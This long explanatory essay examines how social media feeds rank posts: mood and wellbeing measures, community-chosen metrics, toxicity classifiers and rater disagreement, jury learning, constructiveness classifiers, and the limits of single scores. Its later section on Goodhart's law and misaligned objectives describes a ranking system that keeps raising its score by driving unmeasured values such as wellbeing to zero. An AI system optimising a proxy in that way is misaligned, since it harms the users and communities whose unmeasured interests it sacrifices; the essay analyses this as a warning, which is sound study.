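Mood is probably the easiest of the three kinds of wellbeing to influence through ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people, in which seeing more posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms immediately increased sadness and anger. Few people would miss partisan abuse from strangers, but people also feel sad or angry, and should, when they read about a massacre, a flood or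 a corrupt official.

In the toy feed of three posts, with the toxicity penalty at 0.5, the angry testimony scored 0.25, the pet photo 0.50 and the calm argument for an unpopular view 0.15. If a mood model predicts changes of −0.6, +0.4 and −0.2, adding these at full weight gives −0.35 for the testimony, 0.90 for the photo and −0.05 for the argument. The photo ranked last on the survey question about new ideas, but adding the mood score puts it far ahead and pushes the other two posts below zero.

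The mood score penalises the testimony for causing the reaction its author hoped for. It also counts only the reader's feelings. The witness has an interest in being heard, and other people may benefit if an upset reader gives money or votes differently. Even the reader may be glad later that she knows. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Those reports don't show whether the users were worse informed or worse off.

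There are also good reasons for a feed to consider comfort. A person who has read about a war for an hour may learn nothing more from the next ten posts, and nobody has a duty to be distressed all day. For someone at risk of self-harm, protecting their mood may matter more than almost anything else a feed could do. The objection is to using comfort as a general measure of a post's worth. Narrower measures, such as how many upsetting posts a user has already seen that day, would protect people while demoting less news.

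It would also help to ask people the next day whether they were glad to have seen a post, because a painful post could then do well. This question would probably get fewer answers, since many people would have forgotten the post. Settings are another source of considered judgements. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes the preferences that users express through controls as the most robust evidence of what they value in the long term, but notes that only a fraction of users adopt these controls.

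Even a measure of mental health over several weeks can conflict with people's own standards. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who no longer saw toxic posts rated their own good qualities 0.19 SD lower relative to other people's. The researchers suggest that people compare themselves favourably with users who behave badly, and that losing this comparison may have contributed to the participants' symptoms. If so, maximising wellbeing would be a reason to keep some abuse in the feed so that readers could feel superior to it, and many of those readers would reject that reason.

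### Wellbeing as a community defines it

Stray argues that Facebook and YouTube made two mistakes when they began to rank by survey measures. Neither company published any consultation with the people it meant to help or any evaluation of how their lives changed. Both also aimed at individual outcomes, although a community's wellbeing is more than the sum of its members'. For instance, everyone in a town might be happier skipping news about the council, but the town would be worse governed as a result. Better user controls would not solve this, because individually reasonable choices can still combine to produce a bad result.

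His proposal has four steps:

1. Identify the community that the system affects, which may include people who don't use it, and involve them.
2. Choose a measure of wellbeing with them.
3. Use it to judge managers' performance, to rank items, or both.
4. Check what happens and change the measure when necessary.

Managers matter because they can make changes that a formula can't, such as replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one. The fourth step matters because people learn to exploit any fixed target and a community's needs change.

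Stray's best example of the second step comes from a charity that distributes donated food. Researchers helped donors, drivers and local organisations build models of how each group would trade off travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the time since a place last received food. The software ranks the possible deliveries under each model, then uses a voting rule to choose one. The groups don't have to agree on one set of weights, because the software keeps their models separate until the vote.

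A social network is a harder case than a food charity because its news feed serves thousands of overlapping communities, while the charity has a few identifiable groups and one kind of decision. Stray suggests measuring relations between people, such as tolerance or polarization, but warns that lower polarization "may just indicate that minority voices have been effectively silenced". Evaluation is also difficult. The IEEE 7010 standard proposes comparing how users and non-users change after a new ranking is introduced, but Stray could not find a published example.

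Communities may also describe what they want in terms that are hard to turn into numbers. *Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-Being-aware Recommendation Algorithms* (Ognibene, Wilkens and colleagues, 2021) proposes a feed for schools, with a wellbeing measure that pupils, teachers and experts define together. In a related project, adolescents made 168 drawings of their ideal social media. The adolescents' concerns included privacy and openness about how platforms make money, neither of which is a property of an individual post.

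### When the best amount is in the middle

Once a community has chosen what to measure, the measurements still have to be combined. Ognibene and colleagues show that simple methods can give badly misleading results. Suppose five people in a community of 1,000 post extreme hatred that does 10 units of harm each, while 300 people in another community of 1,000 share mildly violent film clips that do 0.5 units each. The average harm is 0.05 in the first and 0.15 in the second, so the community with the hatred looks healthier. Judging a community by its worst-off member avoids this, but could direct all the effort to someone whose problems no feed can fix.

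A linear score, one that rises or falls in a straight line with each measurement, has another problem. Suppose a platform wants readers to see views moderately different from their own, because it thinks that people gain little from posts they already agree with and that posts from the opposite extreme start fights. Let *d* be the distance between the reader's opinion and the post's, from 0 to 1, and let the value be −1 at both ends.

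| Distance *d* | Straight line | Curve: 1 − 8(*d* − 0.5)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same opinion) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (moderately different) | −1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (opposite opinion) | −1 | −1 |

A straight-line score for disagreement cannot favour a moderate amount. If the line slopes, the highest score is at one extreme. A flat line, the only one that scores both extremes equally, penalises moderate disagreement as much as a fight. A curve that peaks in the middle can favour moderate disagreement, and engineers could add it as one more term in an ordinary weighted sum, so the limitation does not apply to weighted sums in general. However, the platform then has to decide how much disagreement is best, and the answer may differ between tax policy and a reader's right to exist.

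The mix of posts in a feed raises the same issue. Partnership on AI recommends ranking whole feeds instead of single posts. Suppose the reader who wants both war news and a good night's sleep values a calm post at 0.6 and a news post at 0.5. A linear score fills all ten places in her feed with calm posts. If each extra post of the same kind adds less, so that *c* calm posts and *n* news posts are worth 0.6√*c* + 0.5√*n*, the highest-scoring feed has six calm posts and four news posts. That feed serves both of her wishes, although she might have preferred three news posts, or five on the day a ceasefire was signed.

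## When is disagreement productive, and can a ranking system recognise it?

A score that peaks at moderate disagreement measures how far apart two opinions are, which is a poor guide to the disagreement's value. Neighbours can become enemies over a slight difference about a parking rule, and people with opposite views on tax can learn from each other for years. Disagreement is productive when it informs people, or lets them act on a dispute, without destroying their relationship. Political theorists and mediators differ on what that requires, and they would rank the posts in the toy feed differently.

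### Reasons, passion and relationships

Deliberative theorists, most of them followers of John Rawls or Jürgen Habermas, think that political decisions should result from reasoning among free and equal citizens. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, by the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), sets out the conditions they place on this reasoning and then criticises them. In the philosopher Seyla Benhabib's version, everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a debate, and anyone may challenge the topic or the rules. The better argument should then prevail. Habermas accepts that no real debate fully meets this ideal.

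By this standard, post C, the calm argument for an unpopular view, ranks above post A, the angry first-hand testimony, because C gives reasons that a stranger can examine. There is some case for showing A too, since testimony can draw attention to a neglected subject, but its anger does not help anyone weigh the evidence.

Mouffe thinks deliberative theorists misunderstand politics. Like Berlin, she holds that values conflict in ways reason cannot settle, so every consensus excludes somebody. Her alternative, "agonistic pluralism", distinguishes an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. Mouffe thinks democracy should give their passions an outlet, and warns that too much stress on consensus makes people apathetic or drives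 them towards conflicts that democratic politics cannot manage.

An agonistic feed would probably put A first, as long as the witness treats her opponents as adversaries. It would also favour C, because an unpopular argument challenges the current consensus. But it would need a limit. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe reserves the category of enemy for people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy, and says that democracies cannot avoid the question of where pluralism ends.

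People who work on conflict resolution try to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, so they care most about what the parties do next. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, take two signs of a constructive discussion from research by Kugler, Coleman and Fuchs on moral conflict: people bring several perspectives into their reasoning, and they ask questions to understand a point of view. By this standard, the text of A and C is not enough to rank them. If readers respond to A's testimony by asking what happened, and to C's calm argument with insults, A has started the better conversation. A ranking system would have to look at the replies or predict them.

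The three standards differ on anger, but all require people to accept that their opponents have a right to take part, which a toxicity score does not measure.

### Rude protest and polite contempt

Researchers distinguish incivility, a rude or disrespectful manner, from intolerance, which denies other people equal standing. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, use this distinction to criticise Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. They argue that elites set the conventions of civility and have used them to dismiss people who protest against injustice. In their view, platforms should moderate intolerance and hate speech but not rudeness.

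Suppose the toy feed also contains post D, a courteous essay arguing that a religious minority should lose the right to vote. The table gives invented scores for each post and two rankings, one by engagement minus half the toxicity score and the other by engagement minus half the intolerance score.

| Post | Engagement | Toxicity | Intolerance | Score with toxicity penalty | Score with intolerance penalty |
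|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry testimony | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C, calm unpopular case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D, polite intolerance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

With the toxicity penalty, the essay against the minority's right to vote ranks above both other posts. A filter that removed posts with toxicity scores above 0.6 would delete the testimony and keep the essay.

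Oh and Downey tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about Ireland's 2018 abortion debate and more than 6 million about abortion in the United States in 2020. They used word lists to identify incivility and intolerance, and software to infer each author's gender and position on abortion. Perspective responded mainly to incivility. In both countries, it gave higher scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. It also missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that used humour or quasi-intellectual language instead of slurs.

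The higher scores do not prove that Perspective would score the same sentence differently for different authors. Women and supporters of abortion rights may have sworn more, in which case Perspective worked as Jigsaw intended. Oh and Downey would still object, because they think anger is a legitimate response to unequal treatment.

Other research supports the claim that intolerance can be polite. According to the science magazine Undark, Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan trained software on posts from the white nationalist site Stormfront and compared them with posts on Twitter and Reddit. She found that white supremacists escape moderation by avoiding swear words and direct attacks. They instead signal their views through habits such as attaching "white" to words like "power" and using plural nouns like "Jews" and "gays". A classifier that learned these habits would catch some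 white supremacists but could also repeat Perspective's early mistake of penalising harmless sentences that name an identity.

The case for not penalising rudeness is weaker when the rude person is powerful. Undark describes a study of 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress, in which the rudest tweets got eight times as many likes and ten times as many retweets as civil ones. If a platform that ranks by engagement dropped its penalty for incivility, those politicians would gain at least as much as the protesters. Civic Signals, a research project that polled more than 22,000 people in 20 countries, suggests a compromise of promoting "connective" posts, which make an argument, in strong language if necessary, without attacking people directly.

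Intolerance is also harder to label than rudeness. For example, some supporters of abortion rights think that their opponents deny women equal standing, and some opponents think that supporters deny it to the unborn. A platform that told its raters which of these denials counts as intolerance would be taking a side. The label works better where almost everyone accepts the equal standing of the people under attack, as with post D.

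Public demand for moderating uncivil or intolerant speech seems modest. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, that compared reactions to uncivil posts, intolerant posts and violent threats. Participants chose what the platform should do, from nothing to suspending the account, according to Political Science Now's *Americans Show Little Support for Content Moderation of Toxic Speech*. The severity of the post and the target of the attack affected their answers, but support for moderation was limited overall.

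### What an average hides

Raters will disagree whatever a platform asks them to look for, and most systems then merge their answers. Suppose half the raters are Muslim and half are not, and they judge two comments.

| Comment | Muslim raters who say "toxic" | Other raters who say "toxic" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a senator's age | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Remark about headscarves | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

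The joke is borderline in both groups. Each group has a clear verdict on the remark about headscarves, but the two verdicts are opposite. A platform might reasonably leave the joke alone and find out what Muslim users hear in the remark. But the two comments have the same average rating, and one extra rater would decide whether a majority vote labelled each comment "toxic" or "not toxic".

Measuring how much raters disagree does not necessarily show whether the disagreement is productive. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a model to predict disagreement, which it measures by how close the average rating is to 0.5. A comment that averages 0.5 would therefore count as maximally disputed, whatever the raters' reasons.

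Real raters disagree a lot. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study of tweets in which agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It also reports Goyal and colleagues' finding that African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments to be more toxic than other raters did. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, even people who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed about why, for example whether it was a threat or an insult.

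### Separating disagreement from error

Some disagreement comes from tired or careless raters. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a method for separating it from real differences of opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method has four steps:

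1. Find raters who judged the same comment twice and calculate *r*, the share of cases in which they contradicted themselves.
2. Use *r* to estimate *f*, the chance that any single answer differs from the rater's primary label.
3. Use *f* to correct the split of opinion on each comment.
4. Compare the classifier's verdict with each person's corrected label instead of with the majority's.

If a rater has the same chance *f* of departing from their primary label each time, they contradict themselves when exactly one of the two answers departs from it. So *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives:

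*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

If a share *p* of raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is:

*p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people who judged the same comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f*, the chance that random error flips a single judgement, is about 0.18. Correcting for these errors changes a 60% to 40% split into roughly 65% to 35%. The majority grows because random errors pull every split towards the middle.

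Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Jigsaw's public dataset of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 repeated judgements. They measured performance partly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A popular model's AUC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against individual people's labels. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority also reached only 0.73, so better engineering could not have closed the gap. A second way of estimating the errors gave the same classifier 0.81, so the exact upper limit is uncertain.

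When someone considered a comment toxic, the majority agreed only 49% of the time. A system that predicted the majority's verdict perfectly would therefore still overrule about half of the individual judgements that a comment is toxic. In a test of words with several meanings, by contrast, the majority label matched 99.7% of people's primary labels.

The method does not solve the problem of the joke and the headscarf remark, because a 50–50 split stays 50–50 after the correction. It also removes one kind of moral ambiguity. A rater who says "toxic" on Monday and "not toxic" on Thursday may have been careless, or she may see good reasons for both answers. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person's answer can depend on which part of an article they focus on, and that such a person might accept either verdict. Their correction still gives the rater one primary label and treats the other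 answer as a departure from it. Asking raters whether they were torn would preserve that information and add only one question.

### Choosing a jury

A system can distinguish the joke from the headscarf remark only if it has information about who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts each rater's answer separately. They trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The raters had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The model combines numerical representations of the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to. It resembles a film recommender, but it can predict ratings for comments that nobody has rated yet.

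A moderator then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any kind. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts each juror's toxicity rating from 0 to 4. It averages the ratings within each jury, then reports the median of these averages and how much the juries differed.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. For Black raters the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only raters' group memberships had an error of 0.81, so a large part of the improvement came from modelling differences between members of the same group. A system that gave every Black juror the same opinion would still rely on false averages, with one for each group instead of one for everybody.

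The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the answers. The raters behind the original dataset were 74% White. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The comments whose verdict changed were more disputed than the rest, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

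In the example, every jury would be split over the joke about the senator, but the verdict on the headscarf remark would depend on the number of Muslim jurors. With nine Muslim members out of twelve, 75% of the jury would vote "toxic", and with three, 25% would. The moderator has to choose the number and can publish it, so others can dispute it. The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If swapping one juror is enough, a ranking system could treat that as a warning that a heavy penalty is hard to justify.

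Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit but does not make it fair. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a moderator could leave out the group that a comment attacks or fill the jury with racists, and a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. The jurors are also predictions of how real people would judge, so they cannot discuss a case or change their minds, and those people may never learn what the software has decided on their behalf. Deliberative theorists in particular should hesitate to call this a jury, since it votes without deliberating.

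Later work suggests the predictions can improve. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) compared three ways of predicting individual ratings from people's demographics, survey answers and earlier ratings. The best one converted this information into a numerical representation, while one borrowed from recommender systems did not beat the baseline.

### Promoting constructive comments

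Jury learning changes who judges a comment, but the jurors still answer a question about toxicity, and a comment that offends nobody can also be useless. Saltz and colleagues, who work at Jigsaw, tried looking for good qualities instead. They built classifiers for three of them:

- A constructive comment makes specific or well-reasoned points that help readers understand the topic, without disrespect or provocation.
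- A curious comment tries to clarify something or asks a follow-up question to understand a person or topic better.
- A personal story describes something that happened to the author or to someone the author knows.

They showed 460 American news readers comments on two *New York Times* articles, one a list of New York's best restaurants and the other an opinion piece about political delusions. Each person saw ten comments per article on a mock-up of a phone screen. One group saw the comments that the newspaper's site displayed first, and each of the other three saw those that scored highest on one of the classifiers. The table gives average ratings for the political article.

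| Readers' rating | Newspaper's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 (not significant) |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

The comments seemed clearly more informative and trustworthy, but the section still did not seem friendly. A respect rating of 2 means "not very confident", and readers of every version thought a newcomer would probably get hostile replies. Ranking by constructiveness also made the commenters seem less hostile to Republican voters, with a rating of 2.62 out of 5 instead of 2.24. None of the rankings significantly changed how likely people were to read the comments on a similar article in future.

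The results depended on the subject. For the restaurant article, constructive comments and personal stories seemed more informative than the newspaper's selection, but curious comments did not, because readers wanted recommendations rather than questions. For the political article, personal stories made no significant difference to any rating, and some readers thought they showed "a lot of emotion" or "bias". This is discouraging for post A, because readers may not value testimony even when a ranking is designed to promote it.

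The experiment is good evidence that the order of comments changes readers' impressions of a discussion. But participants read for a minute or two and could not reply. The experiment therefore does not show whether they later understood the other side better or behaved differently, which is what the conflict-resolution standard concerns.

### Good argument or good manners?

The constructiveness classifier might have found comments with good arguments, or only comments that sound educated. Its definition of constructiveness excludes disrespect and provocation, so a rude comment with an excellent argument should get a low score however well the classifier works. Oh and Downey's objection to Perspective applies here too, although failing to promote a comment is a milder penalty than removing it.

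Between three and ten crowd workers tagged each comment, and the classifier learned to predict the share who would call it constructive. It therefore measures how constructive a comment seems to people who probably did not check the facts or follow up the reasoning. Its AUC was 0.86 on comments outside its training data, so it predicts the taggers' impressions fairly well. If taggers tend to call comments constructive because they have long sentences and formal vocabulary, an accurate classifier will score such comments highly too.

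There are some signs that style affects the scores. The comments that ranked highest for constructiveness were typically longer than the others, and many readers found them tiring. In one of the developers' own examples of curiosity, the commenter begins, "I could not agree more with this article," and then wonders how to convince other people. The commenter is asking a question but shows little interest in what an opponent thinks. Saltz and colleagues did not test whether the scores depend on length, dialect or education, so these signs alone do not prove that style affects them.

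A fairly simple test could show whether a classifier recognises reasoning or style. Researchers could write a sound argument twice, once in formal English and once in slang or with spelling mistakes, and then do the same with a bad argument. A classifier that recognises reasoning should rank both versions of the sound argument above both versions of the bad one. If it ranks the formal bad argument above the informal sound one, it mainly detects style. The test is becoming more important because anyone can now ask a language model to make a comment sound thoughtful.

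The replies to a question are better evidence of curiosity than its wording. If someone asks a question, an opponent answers it and the two go on talking, the question has probably done some good, even if it was blunt. A platform could train a classifier to predict exchanges like this, which would bring it closer to the conflict-resolution standard. But because long exchanges can also be fights, the platform would have to check that the people involved were still willing to talk to each other afterwards.

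## Can one score represent several conflicting values?

A platform that could predict good exchanges between opponents would still have to weigh them against engagement, safety and its other goals, because a feed can show posts in only one order. When that order is bad because the platform chose a poor proxy, a better proxy would help. Other problems would remain even if the platform could measure every value perfectly.

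### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples from feeds are illustrations.

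| Form | What goes wrong | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | The top posts include many whose appeal the model overestimates |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range where the measure worked | Ten minutes of viewing suggests interest, but six hours may suggest compulsion |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure without advancing the goal | A bigger reply button brings more replies but no better conversations |
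| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | Authors fish for replies |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law affects every inexact measure. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus an error, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A post that scores 4 then has a true value of 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A platform that knows how large its errors are can discount high scores, but this changes the order only if the platform is less certain about some posts than others.

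Selecting more strictly for high scores can make results worse, depending on how often the score is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection still helps, but by less and less. If huge errors are common enough, the items with the highest scores can be worse than those just below them.

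For errors of the second sort, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half the items. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. X shows roughly 1% of its candidate posts, and the predictions of survey answers described earlier fell far short of 0.9. This doesn't prove that feeds do harm, because their errors may be less extreme. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that feedback between a recommender and its users could produce very large errors, and they illustrate this with a simplified simulation in which recommendations change the user's preferences.

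### When a score leaves something out

Even a score made of perfectly accurate measures can do damage if it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this case with a model that makes four main assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
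- The score rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one.
- The system keeps raising the score until it can go no higher.

So if the system settles into a stable state, every attribute left out of the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes.

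One example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

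Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. Up to this point, the designers would have good reason to think their score was working. But the system keeps shifting resources because its score is still rising, and it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality, zero for diversity and wellbeing, and a total of 14.1.

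The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be unlimited if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and extreme trade-offs are never worthwhile. To see why in a simpler case, suppose that each extra unit of revenue reduces wellbeing by one unit, and that an amount *x* of either has value 1 − e^(−*x*), so each extra unit adds less value than the one before and each further loss removes more.

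| Revenue | Wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

A score that contains only revenue ranks the last row highest.

A real feed will not follow this table to the end, because software can choose only among posts that exist, some users would leave, and a feed that shows a single viewpoint cannot become less diverse. Omitted values may also rise along with measured ones, as when a funny post cheers people up and gets likes. The theorem is best read as a warning that optimisation will reduce whatever the score leaves out when doing so raises the score.

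It is also not an objection to single scores, because the model assumes that people's true values add up to one quantity. A score that included every attribute with the right weights would therefore be perfect. In practice, though, no score can include every attribute. Stray and colleagues listed more than 30 values relevant to recommender systems, from privacy to awe, and thought a comprehensive list was probably impossible.

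One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the system from changing any attribute the score leaves out, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown.

Designers can also keep revising the score, each time including the attributes that would add the most value per unit of the limited resource. In the four-attribute example, these are revenue and engagement quality at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, no trade-off is worth making, and the designers should switch the system off. This approach is sure to help only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers revise the score.

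The third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the score contains only the attributes that would add the most and the least value, and everything else stays fixed. In the model, this process eventually reaches the best possible state.

All three require designers to track the values they left out, which may be hard to measure. Surveys and long tests can help, but they easily miss small effects on wellbeing. A blunter response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power.

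### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Now suppose the platform measures every relevant value exactly. A reader wants to follow news of a war and to stay calm. One feed scores 10 for news and 0 for calm, another scores 0 for news and 10 for calm, and a mixed feed scores 4 on both. The platform weights news by *w* and calm by 1 − *w*.

| Feed | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | Lower of the two values |
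|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Calm (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixed feed never gets the highest score. It always scores 4, while the other two score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), and one of these is always at least 5. Yet the mixed feed is on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no value can be improved without worsening another, because each of the other feeds is worse on one of the two values.

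Sorting posts by a weighted sum of two scores can miss some Pareto-optimal orders, which engineers can easily overlook. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) propose reordering feeds to favour credible posts. They write that when each post has its own value and credibility score, a platform can find every Pareto-optimal order by varying one weight and sorting by the weighted sum. But if three posts have the scores in the table and most readers look only at the top post, putting the mixed post first is Pareto-optimal, and no weight produces that order.

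Scoring each feed by its worse-served value also produces a single number per feed, and it selects the mixed feed, which scores 4 while the others score 0. Adding the square roots of the two values also selects the mixed feed, which scores 4 while the others score about 3.2. The limit therefore applies to adding raw measures, and some other formulas avoid it.

Maximising the worse-served value has its own drawbacks. It ranks (4, 4) above (100, 3.9), although few people would give up so much news for a tenth of a point of calm. It also requires the two scales to be comparable. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 3), but if the platform measures calm in units a tenth the size, the feeds become (4, 40) and (10, 30) and the ranking reverses.

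A good defense of weighted sums is that the platform can alternate between the news feed and the calm feed, which gives the reader an average of 5 on each value, compared with 4 from the mixed feed. The limit therefore matters only if each feed must serve both values. Alternation may be better for someone who visits every day and can catch up on the war tomorrow, but it is worse for someone who visits once a week, or who needs both an evacuation notice and some reassurance on the same day. And if the second value is freedom from harassment, few people would accept abuse on some days in return for none on others.

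A weighted sum also gives the platform no reason to alternate. Unless the weights are equal, the same feed always scores highest. If they are equal, alternating and showing only war news forever both score 5.

### Values that belong to the whole list

A platform could mix news posts with calm ones in one feed, but it cannot do this reliably if it ranks posts by fixed scores. Suppose there are four posts, two from the left and two from the right. Each day three of them are available for two places, and the platform wants one from each side. Whatever the scores, one post must come last or tie for last. On the day when that post is the only one from its side, the two posts from the other side will take both places, unless a tie is broken in its favor.

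Balance depends on which posts appear together, so better scores for each of the four posts would not help. Whether a post from the left adds balance or reduces it depends on whether the rest of the feed is full of posts from the right or the left. Avoiding repeated stories and limiting how much distressing news a person sees in one sitting also depend on the rest of the feed. Other values, such as giving little-known authors a fair share of attention, depend on everyone's feeds together.

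A platform can score whole lists instead, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten posts from a thousand, even ignoring their order. Ranking software therefore usually uses a shortcut, such as choosing one post at a time and adjusting the remaining scores based on what is already in the list. X lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts in this way. This makes the feed more varied in authors but not necessarily in opinions, since ten authors can all make the same argument.

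A list's score is still a single number, so it can represent balance as long as somebody says how much balance is worth.

### Options with no common measure

A single score can represent any ranking of a finite number of feeds from best to worst, with or without ties, because each feed's place in the ranking can be given a number. A limit that applies to every possible score therefore arises only when there is no such ranking.

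The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options cannot be ranked as better, worse or equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

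A feed may contain items that are hard to rank against each other, such as a report on a ceasefire and a photo of a friend's new baby. If the two had equal scores, making the photo slightly sharper would put it first, which seems too small a reason to rank it higher. Numerical scores cannot represent a pair in which neither item is better and a slight improvement to one doesn't change that, because two scores are either equal or different, and the slightest increase breaks a tie.

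Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which is true. John Broome and others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which option is better. Ruth Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If the first view is right, a correct score may exist although nobody knows it. On the other two views, an exact score is more precise than the values it represents.

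People can still choose without a common measure. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit measures, from incomparable options, between which no comparison holds. There may be no unit that measures the value of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, yet the donation can be morally better. Chang adds that every comparison must be made in some respect. The ceasefire report is better than the photo for following the war but worse for keeping up with a friend.

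Chang thinks a justified choice requires only that the options be comparable. Raz and the economist Amartya Sen require even less, only that no other option be better. On either view, a platform can have equally good reason to put the report or the photo first.

This reply defends the choice, but the score still doesn't record the values accurately, since scores of 0.51 and 0.50 could mean either that the first post is slightly better or that the two are on a par. A platform could preserve the difference by scoring posts under a range of weights that reasonable people might accept, and treating one post as better only if it scores higher under all of them. In the toy feed of three posts, the pet photo beats the calm argument for an unpopular view at any toxicity penalty, because it has more engagement and less toxicity. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle behind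 this ranking, that something better in one respect and at least as good in every other is better overall. The angry testimony can come first or last depending on the penalty, so the platform could mark its place as undecided and vary it from one visit to the next.

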